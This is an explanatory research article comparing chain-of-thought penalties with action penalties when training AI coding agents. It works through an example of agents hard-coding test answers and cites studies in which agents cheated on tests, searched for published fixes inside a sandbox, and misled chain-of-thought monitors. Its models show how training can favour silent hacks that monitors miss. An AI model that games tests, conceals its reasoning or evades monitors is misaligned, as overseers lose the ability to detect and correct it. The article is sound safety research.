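# Penalizing Contemplated Actions versus Executed Actions in Agent Training

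## Thoughts, attempts and actions as targets of a penalty

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a file editor or a command line, so that its text can change something outside the conversation. Most current agents run on reasoning models, which write text for their own use, called a chain of thought, before they act or answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and a grader scores each try. When a try involves something forbidden, the developer can subtract from the score. An action penalty depends only on what the agent did and what it delivered. A reasoning penalty depends on the chain of thought, so a model can incur one for a plan it never carried out.

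The choice is difficult because the chain of thought is also one of the main places where developers look for misbehaviour. A penalty on forbidden thoughts might stop the forbidden conduct too, or the agent might keep misbehaving and only stop writing about it.

### One task, four runs

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the loop inside a coding agent. A program called the harness keeps a history, which begins with the task, and passes it to the model with a list of tools. The model replies with text that usually includes a tool call, such as a request to edit a file. The harness executes the call, adds the result to the history and queries the model again. When a reply contains no tool call, the harness returns it as the final answer and ends the run. The model therefore acts only by writing requests, which the harness can execute or block.

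Suppose an agent has to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, excluding public holidays. It can see five tests, each a pair of dates with the expected number, and the instructions forbid code that works only for those five. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A function that does the task properly must handle weekends, leap years and holidays whose dates change each year, but the agent can also pass the tests by writing code that checks for the five pairs of dates and returns the expected numbers. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. It is a standard example of reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the task or its grading instead of doing the task as intended.

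A run of this task can go four ways:

- The agent never thinks of cheating. The reasoning is about holidays and leap years, and so is the code.
- It considers cheating and rejects it. The reasoning notes that the function could simply return the expected numbers, notes that the instructions rule this out, and moves on to honest code. The cheat is then a considered and rejected option.
- It attempts to cheat and fails. The agent sends an edit containing the five answers, a check in the harness refuses the edit, and the file stays as it was.
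- It cheats. The five answers go into the file and the tests pass. If the chain of thought does not mention the trick, this is a silent hack.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents a similar task: programming problems in which one test was wrong, so that correct code failed it and only forbidden code could pass. Agents running on one OpenAI model and working alone cheated 7% of the time. Small changes in wording had a large effect. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even when it could see a teammate's successful cheat. Those 84 agents behaved honestly, but someone would have to read their reasoning, not just their submissions, to learn whether they had considered copying the cheat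 and decided against it or had never thought of cheating.

Failed attempts are common too. Gui ran coding models on 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects, in a sealed container with no network access and no trace of later versions of the code. Nearly every model still looked for the published fix, mostly on the hardest problems, but the container stopped them. Gui also had to decide what to count as an attempt. Gui counted browsing a project's full history with a routine command as honest work because the command does not directly target newer code, even though it can turn some up. A developer who wants to penalize only actions still has to make such judgements about purpose, and reading the model's reasoning would often settle them.

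### How reinforcement learning acts on the reasoning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and its weights determine how probable each possible next token is. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities. As *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) summarises the usual family of methods, they raise the probability of choices with above-average expected reward and lower that of choices with below-average expected reward. One widely used version, group relative policy optimization, takes the average from a group of tries at the same task. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) gives the formula. For a group of $G$ tries with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of try $i$ is

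$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the try shares that one number. *LambdaPO* (2026) describes the same arrangement as constant credit, spread over each step of the sequence. The chain of thought is part of the sequence, so it receives the credit as well.

If the four runs above form one group, and the honest code in three of them doesn't handle a holiday correctly and fails a test, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the cheating run gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training then makes all the text of the cheating run more probable, including any sentence in which the model planned the trick. It makes the sentence rejecting the trick less probable because that sentence was in a failed run, even though a developer would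 be glad to see it.

Over many groups, a phrase that appears equally often in good and bad runs stays about as common as it was, because the updates push it both ways, while text that correlates with reward becomes more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this in a small simulation, where a trait that the reward function ignored rose when it correlated with reward and fell when the correlation was negative. Reward can therefore shape the reasoning even if no grader reads it.

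Outcome supervision computes reward from the final result alone, while process supervision computes it from the intermediate steps of the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI developers and research institutes, compares the chain of thought under outcome supervision to a model's internal activations, because it is not scored directly and changes only through its contribution to a rewarded answer. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the chain of thought may then contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intention to misbehave. They add that the same weights largely produce both the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers that look good may make the reasoning look good too. Because of this effect, called spillover, even an action penalty could change what the model writes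 in its chain of thought.

Training can act only on what the model produces. In the simulation just described, a trait that appeared in none of the samples could neither rise nor fall. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a game in which a key usually works and the player must occasionally switch to a hammer. When the switch was rare, training on outcomes reduced the small probability that the untrained model gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half. Similarly, special-casing has to occur at least once before reward can make it a habit, and if a model never thinks of cheating, neither penalty is ever applied.

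### What the grader reads

The table shows which penalties each run of the working-days task would incur, assuming the grader detects any cheating shown in the material it is given. Penalties on the final code and on tool calls are both action penalties.

| Run | Penalty on the final code | Penalty on every tool call | Reasoning penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never thinks of cheating | No | No | No |
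| Considers cheating and rejects it | No | No | Yes |
| Attempts to cheat, harness refuses | No | Yes | Only if the reasoning mentions it |
| Cheats | Yes | Yes | Only if the reasoning mentions it |

Only the reasoning penalty punishes an agent that considered cheating but then obeyed the rule. It is also the only penalty an agent can avoid by changing its reasoning text and nothing else. The theory of the two penalties starts with what a model could gain by doing so.

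A penalty is a reasoning penalty, whatever the developer calls it, if rewriting the reasoning can change the penalty while the tool calls and final code stay the same. Suppose a grader is instructed only to decide whether the agent special-cased the tests, and is given the whole transcript as evidence. Two runs submit identical code with five hard-coded dates. The reasoning in one run describes the dates as the expected answers, and the reasoning in the other describes them as a shortcut for common inputs. If the grader fails the first run and passes the second, training will favour the second description, even though the developer meant to penalize only the code. A developer can also create a reasoning penalty by accidentally leaving the reasoning in a transcript sent to a grader.

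The same distinction applies to monitors. A monitor is a system, usually another language model, that reads reasoning or actions and flags misbehaviour so that people can block or review it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for one of the company's strongest models, compares monitors that see the chain of thought without the actions, the actions and outputs without the chain of thought, or everything. A monitor imposes a penalty only if its flags affect the reward, and only the monitor confined to actions and outputs can supply an action penalty.

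Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell from the available record what a model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) stresses that it depends on both the monitor and the model, since a more capable monitor can extract more from the same text and some agents leave clearer text than others. In almost every setting studied in the paper, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs, which gives developers a good reason to monitor reasoning too. But the reasoning can also mislead monitors. In the Astra tests, OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. The monitor wrongly flagged some acceptable runs by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the reasoning contained suspicious-looking tricks, including hacks that the model had tried and then reverted. A penalty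 based on those flags would have punished runs that the reference grading had cleared.

### Why the reasoning carries information

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons, which they call necessity and propensity, why the text a model writes for itself often reflects its actual reasoning, though in principle it need not.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which produce each token by passing information upward through a fixed stack of layers. Information from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through a token that the model writes and then reads again. A calculation with more sequential steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the text at some point. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations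 that a model can perform between one readable point and the next. For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, the upper bound was 11,662 operations. In a Transformer with $L$ layers, $T$ tokens of text and activations of width $D$, the depth grows as $L(\log T + \log D)$, so longer texts hardly raise it. In a recurrent network, which carries its internal state from token to token, the depth grows as $(L + T)\log D$. This is linear in the length of the text, so the model can do far more serial computation without writing anything readable.

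Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested the need for written reasoning in eleven models by adding hints towards a wrong answer to hard science questions. Some hints gave the answer outright, and others gave a rule from which the model had to compute it. All eleven models followed the plain hints more often than chance would explain, frequently without saying so. When the hint had to be computed, most models followed it without saying so at a rate close to chance. The results do not show whether a model was unable to work out such a hint silently or was just less inclined to use it once it had to reason in the open. Difficulty also depended on the model, as most needed written reasoning for long multiplication but Claude Opus 4.8 hardly did.

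Propensity is the habit of thinking aloud where nothing forces it. Dhoot and colleagues found that no model silently followed more than 30% of the hints of any type, even those it could decode without writing. They warn that the habit of thinking aloud could disappear if training rewarded evading a monitor. In the running example, copying five expected numbers into a file takes very little serial reasoning, so an agent that announces the trick probably does so from propensity. A penalty on the announcement then works against propensity, which is a weaker reason for thinking aloud than necessity.

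Even when a model needs a chain of thought to reach an answer, that reasoning can omit factors that influenced the answer. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, gave models a difficult medical diagnosis task and kept only answers that the model had almost no chance of giving without a chain of thought. They compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without a given fact about the patient. The patient's sex had influenced at least 19% of the correct answers and one clinical attribute at least 24%, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. Their explanation is that a model may need the text for one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values, while another factor affects the answer in a single unwritten step. By the same logic, an agent could work through the holiday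 rules at length and special-case the last failing test without mentioning it. The models were fairly small and the task was harmless, so the percentages should not be applied to reward hacking. Bürger and colleagues also expect omissions to become rarer when the hidden part of the reasoning itself requires many consecutive steps.

How much a model needs to write out its reasoning is also changing. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, reported that Astra sends its data through one block of layers several times before it writes anything, a design known as recurrent depth. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* relays a reply from the company's chief scientist that the model's hidden serial depth is not substantially more than GPT-4's. Still,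 in tests that OpenAI published with the model, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra, without a chain of thought, could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take a person 30.9 minutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the equivalent figure was 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI thinks Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words and is also less inclined to do so.

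### Three questions for every experiment

An experiment with either penalty should first measure how the penalty affected what the agent did. For the working-days task, that means checking the submitted code for hard-coded dates.

A separate question is whether a monitor can still catch the hacks that remain (monitorability). Researchers sometimes report only that forbidden reasoning became rarer. That result is hard to interpret because it is equally consistent with a model that has stopped cheating and with obfuscation, in which the reasoning text changes to hide continuing misbehaviour.

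Penalizing certain lines of thought could also make a model less capable, because it might avoid useful reasoning too. An agent that reports a faulty test, as Claude did in Vaid's experiment, has to work out that honest code cannot pass it, which is very similar to the reasoning of an agent about to cheat.

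## What each penalty rewards in theory

Reinforcement learning makes runs with above-average reward more common, so a penalty's effect depends on how it changes the ranking of the runs an agent could produce. A small model of the working-days task illustrates that ranking, using numbers that don't come from an experiment.

Suppose honest work passes the tests with probability 0.6 and a hack always passes them. The agent can work honestly without mentioning the hack, consider the hack and reject it, hack openly (mentioning the hack in its chain of thought), or hack silently. A monitor reads the chain of thought, and the developer subtracts 0.5 from the reward of every run it flags. It flags 90% of open hacks, 40% of runs that consider and reject the hack, 5% of silent hacks, and no honest runs that leave the hack unmentioned. The return of each behavior, its average reward over many runs,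 is the chance of passing minus 0.5 times the chance of a flag. An open hack therefore has a return of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55.

In the last two columns of the table, an action penalty of 0.8 replaces the reasoning penalty and applies whenever a grader detects a hack in the code or tool calls.

| Run | No penalty | Reasoning penalty | Action penalty, 30% of hacks detected | Action penalty, 70% of hacks detected |
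|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no mention | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Considered and rejected | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Open hack | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Silent hack | 1.00 | 0.975 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

### Why the reasoning penalty favours silence

The reasoning penalty pushes the open hack below honest work, but the silent hack loses only 0.025 and now ranks far above everything else. An agent that has been hacking openly would gain 0.05 by giving up the hack and more than eight times as much, 0.425, by continuing it without mentioning it.

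The order in which these runs appear also matters, because the same penalty can reinforce honest work at first and silent hacking later. When a group of tries contains one run of each kind except the silent hack, the average return is about 0.52, and honest work is above average. Adding one silent hack raises the average to 0.63, and honest work falls below it.

Considering the trick and then rejecting it earns the lowest return, which has two side effects. First, once the trick appears in the text, using it returns 0.55 and rejecting it returns 0.40, so training favours using it. This reverses if the penalty is larger than 0.8. The second side effect is on capability. Suppose thinking about the trick helps the agent notice an ambiguity in the tests and raises its chance of honest success from 0.6 to 0.75. The return is then 0.55, still below the 0.60 for never mentioning the trick. With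 these numbers, a line of thought that risks a flag has to improve the pass rate by more than 0.2 before training will preserve it.

A larger penalty could make the silent hack return less than honest work, but it would have to exceed 8, sixteen times the original, because the monitor flags only one silent hack in twenty. At a penalty of 8, an option that the agent considers and rejects would return −2.6. If the monitor flagged only 1% of silent hacks, the penalty would have to exceed 40.

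### Why the action penalty depends on detection

Under the action penalty, the wording of the reasoning does not affect the return. Both honest runs return 0.6, and both hacks return $1 - 0.8d$, where $d$ is the share of hacks that the grader detects. Honest work therefore returns more only if $d$ exceeds 0.5. A hack returns 0.76 at $d = 0.3$, so training favours hacking, but only 0.44 at $d = 0.7$, so training favours honesty.

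More generally, if honest work succeeds with probability $p$ and the penalty is $P$, honesty wins when

$$d > \frac{1-p}{P}$$

On an easy task with $p = 0.9$, detecting an eighth of the hacks is enough. On a hard one with $p = 0.2$, even perfect detection only gives hacking and honest work the same expected reward. This fits Gui's observation that coding models looked for the published fix mostly on the hardest problems. If the grader also penalizes a share $f$ of honest runs, the required detection rate rises, and in the original example $d$ has to exceed $f$ by more than 0.5.

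The detection rate can also differ between hacks. If the grader detects 90% of plain hard-coding but only 10% of a better-disguised trick, the first has an expected reward of 0.28 and the second 0.92, so the action penalty encourages disguise in the code. Each penalty rewards whatever its own detector misses. But an action penalty doesn't reward keeping the hack out of the chain of thought, so a monitor that reads the reasoning but doesn't affect the reward may still catch what the grader missed. This advantage is smaller if the penalty's effect on outputs spills over into the reasoning.

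Near the threshold, a tiny change in detection can switch the best strategy from always hacking to never hacking, even though the best achievable return barely changes. A hack returns 0.608 at $d = 0.49$ and 0.592 at $d = 0.51$. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that small changes in reward produce only small changes in the value of the best strategy, but can make the strategy itself jump where two actions tie. It also shows that entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping choices varied, removes the jump. The agent then picks each option with a probability proportional to $\exp(\text{return}/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a choice between one hack and honest work, the agent would hack 52% of the time at $d = 0.49$ and 48% at $d = 0.51$. The drawback is that it would still hack about 17% of the time at $d = 0.7$. The bonus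 would also do little to prevent silent hacking, which would still account for 96% of runs under the reasoning penalty.

An agent that has learned to avoid penalties may also behave well for reasons that do not apply where there is no grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. One of Meinke's examples is a model that sees it could hard-code the tests but refrains because graders would probably catch it. This model behaves as the developer wanted, but it does so because it believes that $d$ in the table is high, and it would have a reason to hack wherever it believed that $d$ was low.

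### When there is no hack, or no silent one

In some tasks no hack can work, for instance because the harness blocks every route to one, so only the first two rows of the table apply. Those rows score the same under the action penalty, although a penalty on tool calls could still discourage failed attempts. They still differ under the reasoning penalty (0.60 versus 0.40), so it teaches the agent not to mention the trick even though there is no successful hack to prevent. A developer who trained only on such tasks might see forbidden reasoning disappear without learning what the agent does when a hack would work.

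The reasoning penalty looks best where an agent cannot hack without writing out the plan. The silent row no longer applies, honest work at 0.60 beats the open hack at 0.55, and the penalty improves behaviour as intended, though it also lowers the reward for considering a hack and rejecting it. Where silent hacking is possible but less reliable, a silent hack has to succeed more than 62.5% of the time to beat honest work under the penalty of 0.5.

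Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose by leaving reasoning out of its text. They trained two small models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, on simple equations that models of the smaller size needed a chain of thought to solve. They rewarded both correct answers and reasoning that led a monitor to expect a wrong answer. The 3-billion-parameter model left steps out of its text and did them internally, and its accuracy fell from almost 100% to about 60%. A silent hack that succeeded 60% of the time would return 0.575 in the example above, slightly less than honest work. However, the 7-billion-parameter model could mislead the monitor almost completely without the same loss of accuracy. Two models are limited evidence, but they suggest that a task that forces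 one model to reason openly may not force a more capable one to.

### How much the reasoning can reveal

The monitor's flag rates for each kind of run in the example were assumptions. Anwar and colleagues use information theory to work out what limits a monitor's success. They describe a run with four quantities: the prompt $X$, the chain of thought $Z$, the output $O$, and an attribute $Y$ that the monitor should detect, such as whether the submitted code special-cases the tests. The prompt influences the reasoning, both determine how likely each output is, and the attribute depends only on the prompt and the output.

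They then compare two ideal monitors, one that sees only the prompt and one that also reads the chain of thought. Each makes the best possible guess about $Y$. The uplift, $\delta$, is the accuracy of the second minus the accuracy of the first, and it obeys

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}$$

The term $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is the conditional mutual information between the attribute and the reasoning. It measures how much reading $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$, on average, for someone who already knows $X$. It is zero if the reasoning never changes the odds of the attribute. The formula uses nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, or about 0.693 nats.

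The lower limit holds because an ideal monitor can always ignore text that doesn't help. The upper limit holds because an ideal monitor guesses the most probable answer and its chance of being right is that answer's probability, so reading the reasoning can improve the guess only as far as it shifts those probabilities. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits the average shift by the amount of information gained.

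In a small example, the agent hacks in half of its runs on one prompt, so a monitor without access to the reasoning is right 50% of the time. The reasoning either mentions the trick or doesn't, and 10% of the honest runs mention it in order to reject it. The table shows what happens as fewer of the hacking runs mention the trick.

| Hacks that mention the trick | $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ in nats | Accuracy of the ideal monitor | Uplift $\delta$ | Upper limit on $\delta$ |
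|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.368 | 90% | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.102 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 20% | 0.010 | 55% | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, hacks and honest runs mention the trick equally often, so reading the reasoning no longer helps. The upper limit is loose in the other rows and is most useful when there is little information. Anwar and colleagues also calculate the minimum information a monitor needs to reach a given accuracy. For a yes-or-no attribute with even odds, 70% accuracy takes at least 0.119 bits, 90% takes 0.531 and 99% takes 0.919. The first row of the table, converted to bits, is also 0.531. High reliability therefore requires reasoning that reveals nearly everything about the attribute, and a modest loss of openness is enough to make that reliability impossible.

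Accuracy is a poor measure when misconduct is rare. Suppose the agent hacks in 7% of runs, a rate Vaid observed, and mentions the trick in 90% of hacks and 10% of honest runs. A run that mentions the trick then has about a 40% chance of being a hack, compared with less than 1% for a run that doesn't. That difference is very useful for deciding which runs to review, but it doesn't improve accuracy, because "honest" is still the best guess in both cases.

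Reasoning can also be closely tied to the output and still reveal nothing about the attribute. The quantity $I(O;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about the output. Anwar and colleagues show that it is the sum of $I(Y;Z\mid X)$, the information about the attribute, and whatever the reasoning reveals about the rest of the output. If the sum is zero, both parts are zero and no monitor can gain anything from the reasoning. A positive value doesn't guarantee uplift, because all of the information may be in the second part. Suppose the agent always writes down whether its function will use a loop or a library call, and this choice is unrelated to whether it special-cases the tests. The reasoning then contains up to one bit of information about the code but none about whether the agent special-cases the tests.

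This limits how much a developer can be reassured by a task that requires written reasoning. Anwar and colleagues point out that $I(O;Z\mid X)$ must be positive if the agent needs its chain of thought to solve the task, but a positive value doesn't guarantee uplift. They also note that it doesn't prove the agent needed the text, since an explanation invented to fit a finished answer, or an excerpt from the answer, would also make the value positive. They still use this quantity as a training reward, partly because it doesn't require labels for misconduct.

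### What goes wrong in real monitors

Anwar and colleagues divide a real monitor's job into two steps, both subject to error. The monitor first predicts the agent's output from the prompt and the reasoning, then judges whether that output has the attribute. Errors in the first step make up the information gap, and errors in the second make up the elicitation error. Both are averages of a standard measure of distance between the true probabilities and the monitor's. If $\varepsilon$ is their sum, the monitor's accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ below the ideal.

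Suppose the agent writes that it will "use the short table" and then submits five hard-coded dates. A monitor that takes the phrase to mean a table of public holidays has an information gap, since it misreads what the agent is about to do. Another monitor might correctly expect the five dates but make an elicitation error by accepting the agent's explanation that they only save time on common inputs.

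The limit describes the worst case. If the agent will hard-code the dates with probability 0.9 and the monitor assigns that a probability of 0.8, the information gap is about 0.04 nats, and the formula allows a loss of up to 27 percentage points. The actual loss is zero because the monitor would make the same guess with either probability.

The two errors have different remedies. Developers can narrow the information gap by adapting the monitor to samples of the agent's own reasoning and outputs. Using the agent's model as the monitor removes the gap by construction, because the model predicts its own outputs correctly. To reduce elicitation error, developers need a more capable monitor, more computation for each judgement, or better instructions. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which are not good at reasoning in a private code, and they cite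 cases in which misleading rationalizations distracted monitors. A model could still misjudge its own conduct, which would also be elicitation error.

A reasoning penalty can make all of this worse, since the agent escapes the penalty equally well through wording that the monitor misreads or an excuse that it accepts. The agent can also leave the trick out of its reasoning, which reduces $I(Y;Z\mid X)$. A better monitor won't help then, because the information is no longer in the text.

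Anwar and colleagues also prove that an ideal monitor of outputs is never less accurate than an ideal monitor of reasoning, because the attribute depends on the output, which the reasoning monitor can only predict. The gap in accuracy is at most $\sqrt{2\,I(Y;O\mid X,Z)}$, where the information term measures what the output adds about the attribute beyond the prompt and the reasoning. This term is large when the reasoning leaves open details that the attribute depends on. For example, a chain of thought may describe a correct algorithm, while a later coding choice determines whether the program crashes. A plan to special-case the tests is usually broad enough to identify from the reasoning alone.

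With ideal graders, a developer could rely on the action penalty and would never need the reasoning to detect a hack. But real monitors usually do better with the chain of thought, as OpenAI found. Anwar and colleagues explain this kind of result by distinguishing the information a text contains from what a limited reader can extract. The five dates in the code contain the evidence of special-casing, but a sentence announcing the trick is much easier to recognize. The action penalty fails when hacks are hard to detect in the code, which is also when developers are most tempted to penalize the reasoning.

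These results assume that $Y$ is a property of the output. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may not apply when the monitor's target is the agent's computation or the model itself, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested. Options that the agent considers and rejects fall outside the analysis for the same reason. Two runs that submit identical honest code have the same $Y$, even if the agent considered cheating in one of them. The unmentioned influences that Bürger and colleagues found also concern how the model reached its answer rather than the answer itself.

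### How fast training finds the silent hack

Both the table of returns and the information theory describe an agent at one moment. They show that a silent hack would pay, but not how many updates training needs to make it common, or whether training ends first. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* supplies a formula for a single update, which also appears in evolutionary biology as the Price equation. For a trait that an observer can read off the text,

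$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ is how strongly a run shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over all the runs the model might produce, and $\omega$ is the probability of a run after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when runs with the trait gain probability. If $s$ is 1 for a silent hack and 0 for any other run, and silent hacks make up a share $q$ of all runs, then $T$ changes by $q$ times the proportional gain in their probability. An update that makes silent hacks 10% more probable raises their share from 0.1% to 0.11%, or from 10% to 11%. At 10% per update, going from 0.1% to 10% would take about 48 updates.

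Real training works from samples, so luck matters a great deal at the start. One experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking* trained a small language model for 100 updates, with 16 questions per update and eight responses per question, for a total of 12,800 responses. In a run that size, a strategy that occurs once in a thousand responses would turn up about 13 times, while one that occurs once in a million would have about a 1% chance of turning up at all.

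That calculation may be too reassuring because silence can develop gradually. Open hacks differ in how plainly they mention the trick. If the monitor flags the vaguer ones less often, they score better, and the next group of attempts will be somewhat vaguer. Each step needs only a small variation on text the model already writes. The Price equation cannot forecast the pace of this change, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from both before and after the update.

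Other toy models suggest what might affect how quickly silent hacks spread. *Physics of RL* models reward-seeking reasoning, and in its model more diverse training tasks can offset a lower starting probability. If silence behaves similarly, a general habit of not mentioning tricks could be reinforced on every task where a hack is rewarded, while a trick that works on only one task would be reinforced only there. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, illustrates rich-get-richer dynamics, in which an early lead tends to grow. Silent hacks would be less likely at the start of reinforcement learning in a model that habitually thinks aloud than in one that already writes little.

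None of these models gives the number of updates for a real agent. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and notes that the discussion still relies mostly on qualitative arguments. To predict the number for the working-days agent, a developer would need to know how often it hacks silently before training, how much less often the monitor flags a vague mention than a plain one, and how much an update on one task changes the reasoning on others.

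## Experiments that grade reasoning steps for correctness

Most of the evidence that rewarding a chain of thought can improve a model comes from mathematics, where a grader can check each step for mistakes. Marking down a wrong step is formally a penalty on reasoning, but it penalizes errors rather than thoughts about forbidden actions, so these results are of limited use to a developer who wants to stop reward hacking.

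### Grading the answer or the steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, use simple formulas for outcome supervision, which rewards only the final answer, and process supervision, which rewards the steps:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\qquad R_{\text{process}} = \frac{\text{correct steps}}{\text{total steps}}$$

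They also mix the two as $R = \lambda R_{\text{process}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{outcome}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight given to the steps.

Outcome and process rewards disagree when a faulty solution reaches the right answer. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from one of its models. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. The model correctly worked out that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2 and answered 12, which is right. The outcome reward is 1. A person grading the steps would reject the second step, so the process reward is 0.5, and an equal mix of the two rewards gives 0.75.

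The process reward also depends on how the grader checks a step. Palandye and colleagues compare the calculations in each step with those in a reference solution. A check like this would give full marks here because the step contains the expected 6 and 12.

### Training and using a process reward model

A model writes too many steps during training for people to grade them all by hand, so researchers often train a second model to do it. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label the steps of maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral. They then trained a process reward model, a language model that reads a solution up to the end of a step and predicts that step's label as the next token. An outcome reward model, by contrast, learns only from whether the final answer was right.

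To compare whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct:

$$\text{score} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Suppose the process reward model gives the two steps of the face-mask solution probabilities of 0.95 and 0.2. The solution's score is their product, 0.19. Another solution, with a proper explanation of the second multiplication, might get 0.95 for both steps and score 0.90. It would rank higher, although both solutions reach the answer 12.

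One way developers can use these scores is best-of-N selection, in which the model writes N solutions and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't learn what the scorer favours. But a larger N makes it more likely that a flawed solution will get a high score by luck.

The grader's scores can also serve as a training reward. Uesato and colleagues sampled 96 candidates for each step of a solution and kept the one with the highest score. They fine-tuned the model on the completed solutions and ran this cycle five times. Unlike selection alone, this kind of training can teach a model to write whatever its grader scores highly, so evidence on obfuscation has to come from training experiments.

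### What selection and training each achieved

Uesato and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels for the process reward model. The table shows the main results. In every row, the final solution was chosen from 96 samples, either by a vote on the most common answer or by a reward model. The last column is the share of right answers whose reasoning contained at least one wrong step.

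| How the model learned | How the solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then training on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
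| Imitation, then training on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Uesato and colleagues count imitation of human solutions as process supervision because it teaches the steps as well as the answer. Imitation produced about as many right answers as rewarding final answers alone, with fewer faulty steps. Most of the remaining improvement came from selection. Training on the process reward model as well reduced wrong answers from 14.1% to 12.9% and made no clear difference to faulty steps. The figures for steps are rough because they rest on 200 solutions per model and depend on how annotators' judgments are combined. The 3.5% figure would be 0.5% if both annotators had to find a mistake and 6.5% if one was enough.

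The effect of training is easier to see when the model writes only one solution, taking the most probable token each time. After imitation alone, it got 41.1% of the problems wrong. Further training with rewards from the process reward model reduced this to 34.4%, barely better than the 35.0% from rewarding final answers directly. Training with rewards from the outcome reward model gave the lowest error rate, 31.2%.

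That reward model had apparently learned to grade steps. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels, which recorded only whether the final answer was right, 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer, but caution that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

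Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. They fine-tuned their reward models from GPT-4 and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, they mostly showed labelers solutions that ended in a wrong answer but that the current process reward model rated highly. On 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, the process reward model chose from 1,860 sampled solutions per problem and picked a correct one 78.2% of the time. It beat both an outcome reward model and majority voting, and its lead grew with the number of samples. On 234 questions from newer exams, with 100 samples each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

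The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer test with smaller models. They trained the small reward models on the same solutions with different labels, using the large process reward model in place of human labellers. Process supervision gave better results at every amount of data they tested.

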